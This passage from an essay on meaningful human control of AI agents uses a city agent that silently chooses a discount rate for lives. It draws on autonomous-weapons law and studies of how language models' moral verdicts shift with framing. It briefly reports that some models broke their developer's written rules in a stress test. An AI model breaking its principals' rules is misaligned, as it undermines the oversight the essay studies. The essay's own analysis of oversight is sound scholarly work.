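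The legal purpose still applies wherever there is a rule to comply with. Arkin's reply is strongest in these cases, because an agent that always remembers the Treasury's lower discount rate for lives may well do better than a busy official. In a city without a rule, there is no agreed standard for comparing them. We can compare how many civilians soldiers and machines kill unlawfully, but nobody can show that an agent chooses better discount rates than the average official without first settling which rate is right, which people disagree about.

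The dignity objection loses most of its force here. The agent singles nobody out, and it does not attack the people, whose identities nobody yet knows, who will die on the road because the city funded the other scheme. Amoroso and Tamburrini state the principle broadly enough to cover decisions about people's physical integrity and property as well as their lives, but they have armed conflict in mind. The objection regains its force when an agent decides about an identifiable person, for instance by ranking patients for a transplant or rejecting a family's housing application, because a refused applicant can reasonably complain that nobody considered her case.

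The demand for right reasons is also weaker here, but it keeps some force. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, count decisions about how to distribute benefits and burdens among the morally important decisions that people will hand to machines, and note the common worry that machines lack empathy. But residents who object to a discount rate mainly want a justification they can examine, and the agent's state of mind adds little to that. Young's point also applies. An official might choose 5% because it ranks the mayor's favourite scheme first, and the agent is unlikely to have that motive unless somebody gives it one.

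The concern about responsibility also applies here in a milder form, since choosing a poor discount rate is rarely a crime. Residents still need someone who can explain the ranking and change it.

Legitimacy, the question of who may settle a contested value on behalf of other people, matters more for the city than it usually does for a single strike. Once a war is under way, the law has already answered many of a commander's moral questions, but it has not done the same for most cities. Just war theory has a version of this requirement, since a war needs a legitimate authority behind it as well as a just cause. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, asks whether weapons that enter hostilities without human oversight can meet such conditions.

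The argument for legitimacy does not depend on any claim about machines. Reasonable people disagree about how much weight to give future lives, and the city has to act on one answer. Those who lose can fairly ask that the decision be made by a body that has the right to make it and that they can lobby and vote out. An agent would not meet this request even if it picked the best possible discount rate, just as excellent judgement does not give an adviser a seat on the council.

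One could object that the council delegated these choices when it authorised the official, who authorised the agent, and that human analysts choose assumptions every day without a vote. This is a good objection for choices the council knew it was leaving open. It is much weaker for a choice nobody noticed, because it is hard to authorise what one does not know about. A human analyst who enters a rate of 3.5% out of habit has the same problem, so legitimacy gives no reason to prefer people as such. But an agent can repeat an unnoticed choice on a larger scale. If several hundred cities use the same model and it tends towards the same rate, a tendency from its training has settled the question for all of them.

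### Tracking and tracing

These purposes are reasons for a person to be in control, but they don't define when she is. Asaro's demand for a decision shortly before each attack suggests that the official must choose the rate herself, at the moment the agent needs it. The legal scholar Mark Roorda, however, holds that a commander can control a weapon from the planning stage if she follows proper targeting procedures and uses it only where it will behave as she intends.

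Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in time or space. They build on "guidance control", an idea John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed to explain when people are responsible for their own actions. A person has guidance control if the process that leads to her action responds to reasons and is her own. A phobia does not meet the first requirement, because it keeps someone indoors even when she sees a strong reason to go out, and brainwashing does not meet the second, because the resulting process is not the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions on the people and the machine together.

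Tracking is the condition that the system's behaviour changes as the relevant human reasons change. They take the term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose someone switches on a tennis final and sees her favourite win, but the broadcaster is showing last year's match, which the same player also won. If the player has in fact just won again, her belief is true, yet she does not know it, since she would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Tracking excludes this kind of luck by asking what would have happened in other circumstances. It applies to facts as well as to reasons, so an agent that tracks both would satisfy conditionals such as these:

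- If scheme B saved 20 lives instead of 14, the agent would give B more weight.
- If the council held that a life saved in ten years counts almost as much as one saved now, the agent would rank B first.
- If the council held that it counts for much less, the agent would rank A first.

An agent that uses 3.5% out of habit responds to the facts, since with 20 lives, B counts as 14.2 and overtakes A. But it doesn't respond to the council's reasons, because its rate stays the same whatever the council thinks. If the council happens to favour 3.5% too, the city gets the ranking it would have wanted, but only by luck, like the tennis fan.

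To test an agent for tracking by looking only at the order of the list, a tester needs one rate on each side of the tipping point at 3.4%. At a rate of 1%, B counts as 12.7 lives, and at 2% as 11.5, so B wins at both rates. A tester who tried only these two could not tell an agent that follows the council from one that ignores it.

Tracing requires that at least one human who helps to design or use the system be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame her, or react to her in other ways, for her role in those effects. Her responsibility may go back to an earlier moment. For example, a drunk driver who was incapable of responsible action at the time of a crash can still be responsible for it, because she was capable of such action when she decided to drink.

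One person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who know they will answer for it but overestimate the weapon. Between them they have the necessary understanding, but nobody satisfies the condition. The city can easily end up in the same position. The developer's engineers know their model falls back on common figures but have never heard of the two road schemes. The official knows residents will hold her responsible for the ranking, but she doesn't know it contains a discount rate.

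An arrangement can meet one condition and fail the other. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin knows what she is doing and is responsible for the decision. Similarly, when an official knowingly lets the agent pick any rate, the choice traces to her but does not track her reasons or the council's. An unnoticed choice usually fails both conditions. A stated choice can meet both, as long as the agent follows the instruction and somebody understands what effect the figure has.

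Control of this kind does not guarantee a good result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon does what she wants and she is clearly responsible for the crime, so both conditions hold. Similarly, if a council voted for a 10% rate to please present voters, that would shrink B to 5.4 lives, and the agent that carried out its decision would also be under control. Future residents would still have a complaint against the council, even though humans had made the choice.

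The two conditions can also be partly met. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) adapts them to research, where a method has to respond to the standards of a scientific community and scientists have to be able to follow how it reached its result. In this version, control increases as the conditions are more fully met. A city might have a lot of control over an agent's accident forecasts but hardly any over its discount rate. Ratti's version also shows how an agent can track the wrong group's reasons. An agent that follows standard practice among economists responds to their reasons, which the council may never have adopted.

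### Proximal and distal reasons

Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio refined the idea of tracking by sorting reasons by their distance from the action. Baum and colleagues describe proximal reasons as close to the action in time and narrow in content, such as the intention to brake now, and distal reasons as the plans, values, role commitments and institutional norms behind the action.

Mecacci's example is a dual-mode car, which either a person or a computer can drive. In automatic mode, the car may slow down, merge and yield to pedestrians correctly, but still organise the trip around speed when the driver's plan was to get home safely rather than quickly. Each manoeuvre would then respond to the right proximal reason, but the trip as a whole would fail to track the driver's plan, which is the distal reason.

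The road-safety agent can go wrong in the same way. It has good reasons to use the latest accident figures, express both schemes in the same unit and keep the list to one page. It may respond to all of these reasons and still miss the council's commitment to treat future residents fairly, because the request for a ranking does not mention it. Checking each step separately would not reveal the problem, because a discount rate of 3.5% looks reasonable on its own.

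Distal reasons also help explain how control can work at a distance. A resolution the council passed last year can govern this year's ranking if the agent responds to it, even if nobody is present when the number goes into the formula. Baum and colleagues want principals to write such reasons down in advance, in what they call a normative agenda. Even a loosely worded commitment can be enough for some tasks. If "fairness to future residents" rules out every rate above 3%, scheme B wins on every remaining reading, so the agent does not need an exact figure. If the tipping point were 1%, the same words would not decide the ranking.

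### Whose reasons should the agent track?

Tracking requires the system to respond to human reasons, but the definition does not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under control even if it ignores its user and follows designers or legislators, provided that theirs are the relevant reasons. For a self-driving car, they suggest that the relevant reasons would come from the traffic rules that society sets through public authorities and some unwritten conventions of the road, and probably not from one driver's interpretation of them. The city's equivalent would be a rate that the council or the national government has adopted. The developer's preferences would not qualify merely because a human holds them.

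In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the considerations a person takes herself to act on, from normative reasons, which really count in favour of an action whether or not they move her. Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful control has to track normative reasons, since a principal may be moved by considerations that carry no weight. But Veluwenkamp also found a deeper difficulty with tracking, because some normative reasons may hold for everyone. If saving more lives makes the world better, that may be a reason for the mayor, for her opponents and for a stranger on another continent. A system that tracks this reason responds to all of them equally, so we cannot use tracking to determine whose control the system is under or who should answer for it.

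Suppose the morally correct discount rate for lives is 1%, and the council has voted for 5%. An agent that tracks what is right will rank B first, while one that tracks the council will rank A first. The first agent acts on better reasons, but it is odd to say the council controls it, and nobody else seems to either.

Developers may find such an agent appealing. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a good, generally intelligent machine has to make its own moral judgements. On this basis, one could reply to Veluwenkamp that it does not matter who controls the agent as long as the right thing happens. That reply is most convincing when everyone can recognise the right thing. It is of little help to a city whose residents disagree about the rate, because each side would want the agent to follow that side's view of morality.

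Baum and colleagues answer the problem by appealing to roles. A supervisor has reasons to make time for her students that other people lack, and a member of an institution is bound by its rules on confidentiality. The value behind a rule may matter to everybody, but the rule is in the agent's instructions because of the principal's position. An agent that tracks these reasons is therefore tracking the principal's own reasons. A British official has a reason to discount lives at 1.5% because she appraises public spending under the Treasury's guidance, but a philosopher who thinks the guidance is mistaken is free to use another figure in her own work.

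The reply works only when the principal has a suitable role, as Baum and colleagues themselves state. A private person who asks an agent how to divide her donations between present and future causes may have no role that bears on the question. Roles can also conflict with personal convictions. An official who believes that any discounting of lives is wrong has to decide whether the agent should follow her convictions or her role, and she may not notice this choice until she sees the ranking. Even a clear role may not determine a figure, because two careful officials in similar cities can reasonably weigh the same considerations differently.

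Identifying the principal also does not fully settle what that person may legitimately decide. The official's role may entitle her to rank road schemes but not to decide how much the city owes its future residents. In that case, her role still gives her a reason to put that question to the council before the ranking depends on the answer, and an agent can track that reason.

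## Predictability: knowing in advance what the machine will do

A council can leave a value choice to its agent with less risk if it knows beforehand how the agent will decide. In the weapons debate, the word "predictability" covers three different properties:

- Reliability means that the machine seldom fails at its task.
- Foreseeable behaviour means that people who know the machine can tell how it will respond to a given situation.
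- Foreseeable effects means that they can tell what this response will lead to in the place where they use it.

A landmine is reliable, and its behaviour is easy to foresee, because it explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. But its effects are hard to foresee, because whoever lays it can't know whether a soldier or a farmer will step on it, or in which year.

A model can also become unreliable when the setting changes, so a good test score in one landscape is weak evidence of how it will perform in another. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

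### How limits make an uncertain weapon acceptable

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS bans the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit "in the circumstances of their use", so the same munition may be lawful at sea and unlawful over a town. Foresight alone does not satisfy the rule, because a commander who knows that her munition will hit a market as well as a radar station has still not limited its effects. The ICRC regards this ban as a practical form of the older prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

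The rule does not require a perfectly predictable weapon, because commanders can restrict how it operates through measure B's limits on targets, duration, area and engagements. Most of these limits already appeared in the group's 2023 report, according to Digital Watch.

Take the circling munition that dives on radars. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one civilian transmitter with a radar-like signal switches on per hour in every 100 square kilometres. The expected number of lookalikes within the munition's reach is

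rate × area × time

If the munition searches 25 square kilometres for half an hour, the expected number of lookalikes it meets is 0.125, or roughly one chance in eight of meeting any. If it searches 400 square kilometres for six hours, the expected number is 24, although the munition is equally bad at telling the signals apart in both cases. A cap of one engagement limits the damage further, even if the commander's estimate of the rate is wrong by a factor of ten. The perimeter rule in measure E defines the area she can check for civilians before launch. Whether a one-in-eight risk is acceptable depends on the harm she expects and the military advantage she hopes for.

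Defensive missile systems are often easier to predict, since they protect a fixed place and few civilian objects fly towards it at the speed of a rocket. But this depends on a narrow definition of the target. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members, after the system classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. A British military inquiry criticised the criteria for that class as very broad, because they covered such missiles worldwide rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. Someone who had studied the criteria could have foreseen how the system would behave, but the effect depended on which other aircraft were nearby.

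A forecast also holds only while the machine stays the same. Measure C therefore restricts changes during a mission, and the draft calls for states to review any later modification that significantly affects how a weapon finds and engages targets.

### A reversal rate for value choices

The road-safety agent is reliable if it calculates correctly. Its behaviour is foreseeable if the city knows which discount rate it will use, and its effects are foreseeable if the city knows which scheme will rank first as a result. The behaviour is the difficult part, because testers have no agreed rate to compare the agent's choice with.

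Testers can still check whether the agent's answer stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. An official who writes "compare A and B" should get the same winner as one who writes "compare B and A". The reversal rate is the share of value choices that come out the other way when only irrelevant wording changes. To measure it, a tester writes each task in two ways that ask for the same thing, runs both, and counts the tasks in which the outcome differs:

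reversal rate = tasks with a changed outcome / tasks tested

Models can also give different answers to the same text, so the tester should run one version twice to measure this baseline variation. Only the variation beyond that baseline is due to the wording, although the city has reason to dislike both kinds of variation.

Suppose the agent has a reversal rate of 5% and produces 200 rankings a year. About 10 of them would have come out differently if the official had phrased the request another way, so those results are arbitrary. If reversals were independent, there would usually be between 4 and 16 a year. Nobody can identify them by reading the rankings, but the city can have the agent run every task in both wordings and send an official the ones that disagree. That doubles the computing but leaves her about 10 rankings to examine instead of 200.

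But reversals are unlikely to be spread evenly. A scheme that saves 100 lives now will rank above one that saves 10 later, no matter how the question is worded. If 40 of the 200 rankings are close calls and all 10 reversals occur among them, the reversal rate for close calls is 25%. The overall rate is only 5% because it includes the 160 rankings that were never in doubt.

The tester also has to decide which changes are irrelevant, which is partly a judgement about values. The order of two schemes is irrelevant, but replacing "future residents" with "children not yet born" might reasonably affect how much weight someone gives these people.

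### What tests of models have found

Models give some of their most consistent answers when asked for medical advice. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that favour different values, such as holding a psychiatric patient against her will or discharging her. They gave each case to 12 models ten times. Eleven of the models gave the same answer every time in at least half the cases. The researchers then tested three models with the morally important sentences rewritten, first to say the same thing in other words and then to reverse the moral content.

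The evidence from everyday conflicts is less reassuring. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, all now old, judged each post in its original form and in several altered ones. On a smaller sample, the researchers changed only the set-up, not the story, for instance by moving the instructions into the separate message that configures the model.

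| What changed | Chandak and colleagues | van Nuenen and Sachdeva |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same text run again) | 3% | 8.3% |
| Wording or trivial details | under 9% | 7.5% |
| Narrator's point of view | not tested | 24.3% |
| Place of the instructions | not tested | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | not tested | 22.8% |
| Moral content reversed | 23% | not tested |

The percentages are the shares of answers that flipped. Small changes of wording add little or nothing to the models' ordinary variation, so a city need not worry much about which synonyms an official chooses. The set-up is more troubling, because the software's developer usually decides where the instructions go, and users may never see them. The reversals in the Reddit study clustered in unclear cases, as one would expect. When a model had blamed nobody, its verdict flipped 54.0% of the time across the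 altered posts, compared with 8.9% when it had blamed the other party.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, used a stricter test. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, proposing once that someone should do a certain thing and once that he should not. A model that agrees with one proposal ought to reject the other. On average, eight American commercial models appeared to support the act 25% of the time with the positive wording and 34% with the negative one. For four small open models, the figures were 24% and 77%. Some dilemmas produced larger swings. In one about robbing a shop to pay for a daughter's surgery, apparent support among the American models rose from 40% to 98%.

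The swings are called "apparent" because the test counts every rejection of "he should not" as support for the act. Human coders read a sample of these endorsements and found that 38% were not genuine. In many of those, the model had reasoned against the act, so the true swings are probably smaller. Reasoning before answering reduced sensitivity. On a scale from 0 to 1, Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without it. Sensitivity was higher in financial dilemmas (0.65) than in medical ones (0.36), which would matter to a city that uses agents for budgets, but each figure is based on only two dilemmas.

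People may do better on this test. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models' answers, unlike the participants', depended on whether a question was framed towards "yes" or "no". Other experiments have found that the framing and order of options sway human moral choices too, so it would be unreasonable to require a reversal rate of zero from an agent that replaces an official.

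In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of wrongs, each violating a different moral principle, and asked which was worse. They used the answers to work out how each model ranked seven principles. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the order within the pairs changed the ranking or left choices that fit no ranking. This could result from a fairly modest reversal rate for single choices, because seven principles make 21 pairs and one flip can alter the whole ranking. If each pair had an independent 10% chance of flipping, the chance of at least one flip would be 1 − 0.9²¹, or 89%. Some of the changes were much larger, though. In one set of answers from Grok, a principle dropped from the most serious of the seven to the second least serious.

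Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging can make a model look more consistent than it is. When they pooled all the answers, four of the five models had a clear ranking of principles, and these rankings were nearly identical. For three of those four models, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. A supplier who reports how its agent weighs present and future lives "on average" may therefore be describing a weighting that the agent never uses in any actual task.

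A low reversal rate can also be misleading. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models, separately varying the direction of the question, the printed order and the answer labels. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the answer words and their position. Several of the newest models showed the opposite pattern. Flipping the question made hardly any difference to their answers, but they had a marked underlying bias toward one of the verdicts. The answer format distorted results less when models stated their decision in free text and a second model transcribed it. For the city, this suggests testing finished rankings rather than asking the agent yes-or-no questions.

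These studies measured answers to dilemmas, not how often an agent reverses a ranking of public spending. Most also used models that newer ones have surpassed, and Wasson and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning. The 5% in the worked case is therefore a plausible assumption, and a city would have to measure its own rate.

### Disagreement between models

An agent can be consistent and still disagree with every other agent. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* scored responses from twelve models from 0 to 6 for how strongly each response favoured a value. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000. The scores don't measure whether a single model would repeat its answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that pairs of models gave the same verdict on 63%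 to 77% of the original posts, even though GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96% of them.

Rewording a task exposes inconsistency within a model, while running the same task on another supplier's model exposes disagreement between models. Inconsistency makes some of the city's rankings this year arbitrary. When models disagree, a purchasing officer who switches to a cheaper one may change the result from A to B in every case, without anyone having decided to value future residents differently.

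An update from the same supplier could also have this effect. Chandak and colleagues warn that their results describe particular versions of the models. One remedy, suggested by the draft rule on modified weapons, is to keep a set of old rankings, rerun them after every update, and have someone look at those that changed.

Disagreement can also reveal choices that nobody had noticed. In the stress test, all five OpenAI models broke their developer's written rules in 9.7% of the scenarios on which they disagreed most and 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least. This difference helped the researchers locate the contradictions in the rules. If a city runs its road-safety task on two models and they pick different winners, the city learns that the ranking depends on something it never specified. It learns less if both models pick B, since both may have used the same common rate.

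### One rate for 500 cities

Suppose a developer fixes every inconsistency, and the agent now discounts lives at 3% whatever the wording, without mentioning it. Its reversal rate is zero, and anyone who knows about the 3% can predict its rankings exactly. But the choice still goes unnoticed, the council still hasn't made it, and being able to predict it doesn't mean there is a good reason for it.

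*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that trained a small model by rewarding it for good moral arguments, with the model itself as the judge. On ambiguous dilemmas, the share of verdicts that flipped when the options swapped places fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. The model's judgement did not improve to match. It sided with the narrator almost as often as before (44.0% of the time, down from 45.3%), and its accuracy at choosing the right moral for a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. A developer who optimises for a low reversal rate may get a more decisive agent without better judgement.

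Consistency can make matters worse when many people rely on the same agent. Suppose 500 cities must each choose between A and B, and all of them would, on reflection, discount lives at 5%. B is then worth 8.6 present lives and A is worth 10. A consistent agent that always uses 3% ranks B first everywhere, and the cities together lose the equivalent of about 700 lives by their own standard. An agent that switched between 3% and 5% at random would give the wrong answer to only half the cities, and they would lose about 350. If the cities would have chosen 3% after all, the consistent agent causes no loss and the random one causes a loss of about 100. Random errors thus partly protect against a bad default, but they add losses when the default is good. A city should want to know the agent's default rate, though it would be foolish to want a random agent.

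The medical study contains evidence of this pattern. The 25 American physicians who judged the same 50 cases often disagreed, and in 24 cases neither recommendation had the support of more than 70% of them. A single model usually gave the same answer each time it was given such a case. A patient can change doctors or ask for a second opinion, but everyone who consults the same model gets advice based on the same priorities, a danger that Chandak and colleagues call a "deployment monoculture". Four of the 12 models gave the patient's autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, while the physicians as a group gave it 44%. These weights depend on how the researchers labelled the cases, and they shifted when other physicians relabelled them, but the gap between these four models and the physicians is large.

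As a group, the models were about as diverse as the physicians. A hospital could therefore consult several of them and show its doctors where they differ. Choosing which models to consult and how to weigh their answers would be a value choice too.

The Treasury also imposes a single rate on a whole country, which has advantages because similar towns get similar treatment. But the Treasury publishes its rate with reasons, and the independent review by Freeman and Groom could argue for a different one, whereas the agent's 3% has had neither published reasons nor independent review. The agent's predictability does help once a single auditor discovers the figure, because all 500 cities can then find out what rate they have been using. Whether they can also see why the agent uses that rate is a question of understanding rather than predictability.

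### Limits without a perimeter

A commander can make an imperfect weapon acceptable by limiting the area where it operates. An agent's choice of discount rate can't be confined in this way, because an official may copy the rate from one spreadsheet into the next, and a ranking that used it may become the precedent for later ones. The limits on duration and area in measure B therefore have no direct equivalent for AI agents, except limits on how long the agent works and which files it may touch. Limits based on the number of actions, reversibility, stakes and the number of people affected look more promising.

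A limit on the number of actions carries over most easily, because it works like the cap on engagements. At a reversal rate of 5%, an agent that must stop for review after 20 rankings will have produced about one arbitrary result, compared with 10 if it stops after 200. But the cap applies to each city separately. If 500 cities each produce one ranking, they all stay within their limits even though the shared default affects all of them. Only someone with information about all the cities, such as the developer or a national regulator, could set a limit on their combined use.

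Reversibility also carries over well. The agent may draft a ranking, which the city can redo in minutes, but it may not sign the contract to build the scheme. This limit requires no agreement about values, since people who disagree about future lives can still agree that withdrawing a draft is easier than moving a junction. It protects the city only if somebody examines the draft before signing the contract.

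Stakes are harder to limit because their size may depend on the disputed judgement. A rule that lets the agent handle anything worth "fewer than nine lives" would cover scheme B at 5% but not at 3%, so the rate the agent picked would determine whether it could decide on the scheme. The city should set the limit in quantities that don't depend on the rate, such as the budget or the undiscounted number of lives. It also needs a limit on the total, since many small decisions can add up to a policy with a large effect, as they did for the research leader whose agent turned away her students one meeting at a time.

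A limit on the number of people affected has the same difficulty in a worse form. A commander can estimate how many people live within her perimeter. The city can count its present residents, but it would also have to decide whether to count those who will use the road in thirty years, and the limit was supposed to apply before anyone settled how much they matter. A count of current residents is still usable as a rough trigger for review, but it would miss decisions that mostly affect people who aren't born yet.

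A range of discount rates may be the closest equivalent to a perimeter. Suppose the city lets the agent rank two schemes on its own whenever the same one wins at every rate from 0% to 5%. If scheme B saved 20 lives instead of 14, it would win at any rate below about 7.2%, so the agent could proceed. The official would not need to know which rate the agent used, and unpredictability in that choice would do no harm, because every rate in the range would give the same ranking. With 14 lives, the winner changes at 3.4%, which is inside the range, so the ranking goes to a person. Someone still has to choose the range, and people who reject all discounting or favour 8% may object to it, but a range is easier to agree on than a single rate.

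## Understanding: what the overseer must know

When a ranking goes to an official because the top-ranked option depends on the discount rate, she has to understand what the agent did before she can decide. Roff and Moyes ask something similar of a weapon's user. Musco Eklund (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reviewed the definitions that states and campaigners had proposed by then. Understanding the weapon and understanding its environment recur as separate elements, but "understanding" has no settled meaning, and people have to interpret it for each use.

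### What a commander needs to know

The user of the circling munition should know whether she wants the radar destroyed or only silent for an hour while aircraft pass, because if silence is enough, the munition can succeed without striking by scaring the crew into switching the radar off. She should know which signals trigger a dive, how close the match has to be, and what happens if the radar stops transmitting mid-dive. She also needs to know whether a nearby harbour or airport transmits similar signals.

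The commander does not need to read the code to know any of this. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' "functional understanding" a key component of meaningful human control but does not define it. A workable definition is that a commander has functional understanding if she can correctly say what the weapon would do in the situations she is likely to meet, including those in which it fails. A driver has this kind of understanding if she knows that her car takes longer to stop on ice, even if she could not draw the braking system. An engineer who knows every line of the munition's software but does not know about the harbour radar does not understand enough to launch the munition there.

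*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists three ways an operator can lack this knowledge. She may be ignorant of the system, for instance if she wrongly believes that the munition can distinguish a military radar from a civilian one. She may trust it too much, perhaps because fifty strikes in a row went well. Or she may know the weapon thoroughly but not know that the airport reopened yesterday.

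The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS relies on testing, training and interfaces to prevent such gaps. Tests show where the weapon fails, training teaches commanders and operators the results, and the interface shows them what the weapon is doing. Each of these safeguards can fail. Stop Killer Robots urged caution about tests based on simulations, which can include only the transmitters their designers thought of. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants wanted new training after every update to an AI system, and some objected that the draft merely recommends testing and training.

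An earlier version of the report called for effects that are "explainable to those responsible for their use", which specified who must receive the explanation. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked states to restore the passage. The adopted report requires only that the weapons' use and expected effects "can be understood", as the chair put it in the United Nations transcript, and he did not say by whom.

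Functional understanding is harder if the weapon recognises targets with a trained network, because even its engineers may not know what triggers an attack. Ratti describes networks that sort medical scans into "cancer" and "no cancer" by using non-medical information in the image. Scientists find such shortcuts hard to anticipate because the features a network learns often don't match any human concept. A commander with such a weapon has to rely on how it behaved in tests and on her own judgement of whether the battlefield resembles the test conditions.

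### What a value choice adds

A commander knows that somebody has to choose a target. The road-safety official may not know that there is anything to choose. Suppose the agent sends her this:

| Scheme | Lives saved (present value) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 1 |
| B | 9.9 | 2 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the report never mentions a discount rate. To understand the ranking, she has to notice that a value question arose and know which alternatives were open and which consideration decided the result.

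She might have noticed the question if the table had given the unadjusted figures of 10 and 14, because readers would have wondered why the scheme that saves more lives came second. But if the agent had used a rate of 3%, B would have come first with 10.4. Readers would have expected the scheme that saves more lives to come first, so they would have had no reason to ask about the rate, even though the ranking still depended on it.

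An alternative is live if someone with a say in the decision could reasonably adopt it. Other discount rates are obvious examples, but the agent also chose to count lives when it could have counted years of life. Suppose scheme A protects a crossing beside a care home, where the people it saves would live another 8 years on average, and B protects one near a school, where they would live another 65. A then saves 80 years of life and B saves 910 before discounting, and B stays well ahead at any rate from 0% to 5%. Many people would object to a method that values the old so much less than the young, but an official who knows about discount rates and not about this alternative still knows only part of what the ranking depends on.

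To find out what decided the result, she can change one input at a time. If the discount rate falls from 3.5% to 3.3%, B wins. B also wins if it saves 15 lives instead of 14. So A came first both because of the discount rate and because B saves only 14 lives. But the council can vote on the rate, not on how many people a crossing will save. A useful explanation names the consideration that is open to decision, and in this case one sentence is enough: "A ranks first at discount rates above 3.4%, and B at rates below."

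A complete record of the agent's work cannot replace that line. The 3.5% may be in a spreadsheet cell that anyone can open, so the ranking "can be understood" in the adopted report's sense even if nobody looks at the cell. An official with dozens of rankings to approve and little time to review them probably won't look at it.

The official's aims are also less clear than a commander's. Roff and Moyes assume that the user knows what outcome she wants. The official wants to save lives with the money available, but she may never have considered how much a life saved later should count until she sees the figure of 3.4%. An explanation can make her aware of the question, but she or the council still has to form a view.

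### The noticing problem

A city could tell its agent to refer every moral question to a person, but the agent can only refer the questions it recognises. If it treats 3.5% as a technical default, it will never mention the rate, even though it is following the instruction faithfully. This kind of deference is attractive because it seems to spare the developer the work of giving the agent good moral judgement, but the agent needs some of that judgement to recognise moral questions.

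The agent can also err in the other direction. Suppose a road appraisal involves 200 small decisions, of which four are value choices that could change the ranking. An agent that recognises three in four of these, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, sends the official about 13 questions, ten of them on trivial matters such as how to round the figures. If its chances of recognising each value choice are independent, it catches all four only 32% of the time. The official can't tell from her list of questions whether one is missing. If the developer makes the agent more sensitive, it will miss fewer value choices, but she will get more trivial questions and probably read the whole list less carefully.

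A checklist helps with familiar cases. For example, the city could require the agent to report any discount rate it uses. But the agent can make the same judgement about future benefits without using a discount rate. If it counts only benefits in the first five years, a fairly common way to simplify an appraisal, scheme B is worth nothing, and the agent can truthfully report that it used no discount rate. Recognising that the cut-off belongs on the checklist requires knowing why discount rates are on it.

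An overseer who varied every number in the calculation would catch both the rate and the cut-off without needing any moral insight. This would not reveal that the agent counted deaths but left out serious injuries, because no number in the spreadsheet represents that decision. Running the task on another supplier's model might reveal the omission, unless that model also leaves out serious injuries.

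An agent that defers needs less philosophical competence, but it still needs some. Recognising a disputed question is easier than answering it. A clerk can notice a legal problem in a contract and pass it to a lawyer, but only if she knows some law. Similarly, the agent has to know what people disagree about and why, and judge whether the disagreement matters to its task.

### How well models notice

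Moral sensitivity is the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Discerning What Matters* that most tests pick out these features for the model. A typical written dilemma leaves out irrelevant detail, uses words such as "steal" or "lie", and ends by asking for a moral verdict.

In their first experiment, the researchers gave six models 12 such dilemmas from published collections. Each model listed the relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a verdict and said what else it would want to know. Members of the public did the same, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each dilemma. Then 590 other people compared answers in pairs. Four of the six models beat the public at identifying relevant features, and none did significantly worse on any task.

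The second experiment used 12 new stories without the loaded language and with the relevant features buried among irrelevant details. This time three models did significantly worse than the public at finding the features. The researchers estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about 53% of comparisons with the human answers in the first experiment and 41% in the second. The models could still give reasons for the features they found and reach clear conclusions about as well as people. The researchers also tested professional philosophers, who did no better than the public.

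The reversal is not very large, and noise may not be its only cause. The two experiments also used different stories and different judges, most of whom lived in North America in the first and in Britain in the second. The other three models did not differ significantly from the public in the second experiment, and all six models are now old.

Newer models look better on a related test. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them 1,000 short cases, first clean and then with distractions such as an emotional anecdote, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. They used a program to score how similar in meaning each model's lists of features were with and without the distractions. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for answers to unrelated cases. The distractions often changed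 how many features a model listed, but apparently not their substance. A model that gave the same vague list every time would also score well, as the researchers point out, so the test is better at detecting failure than at proving sensitivity.

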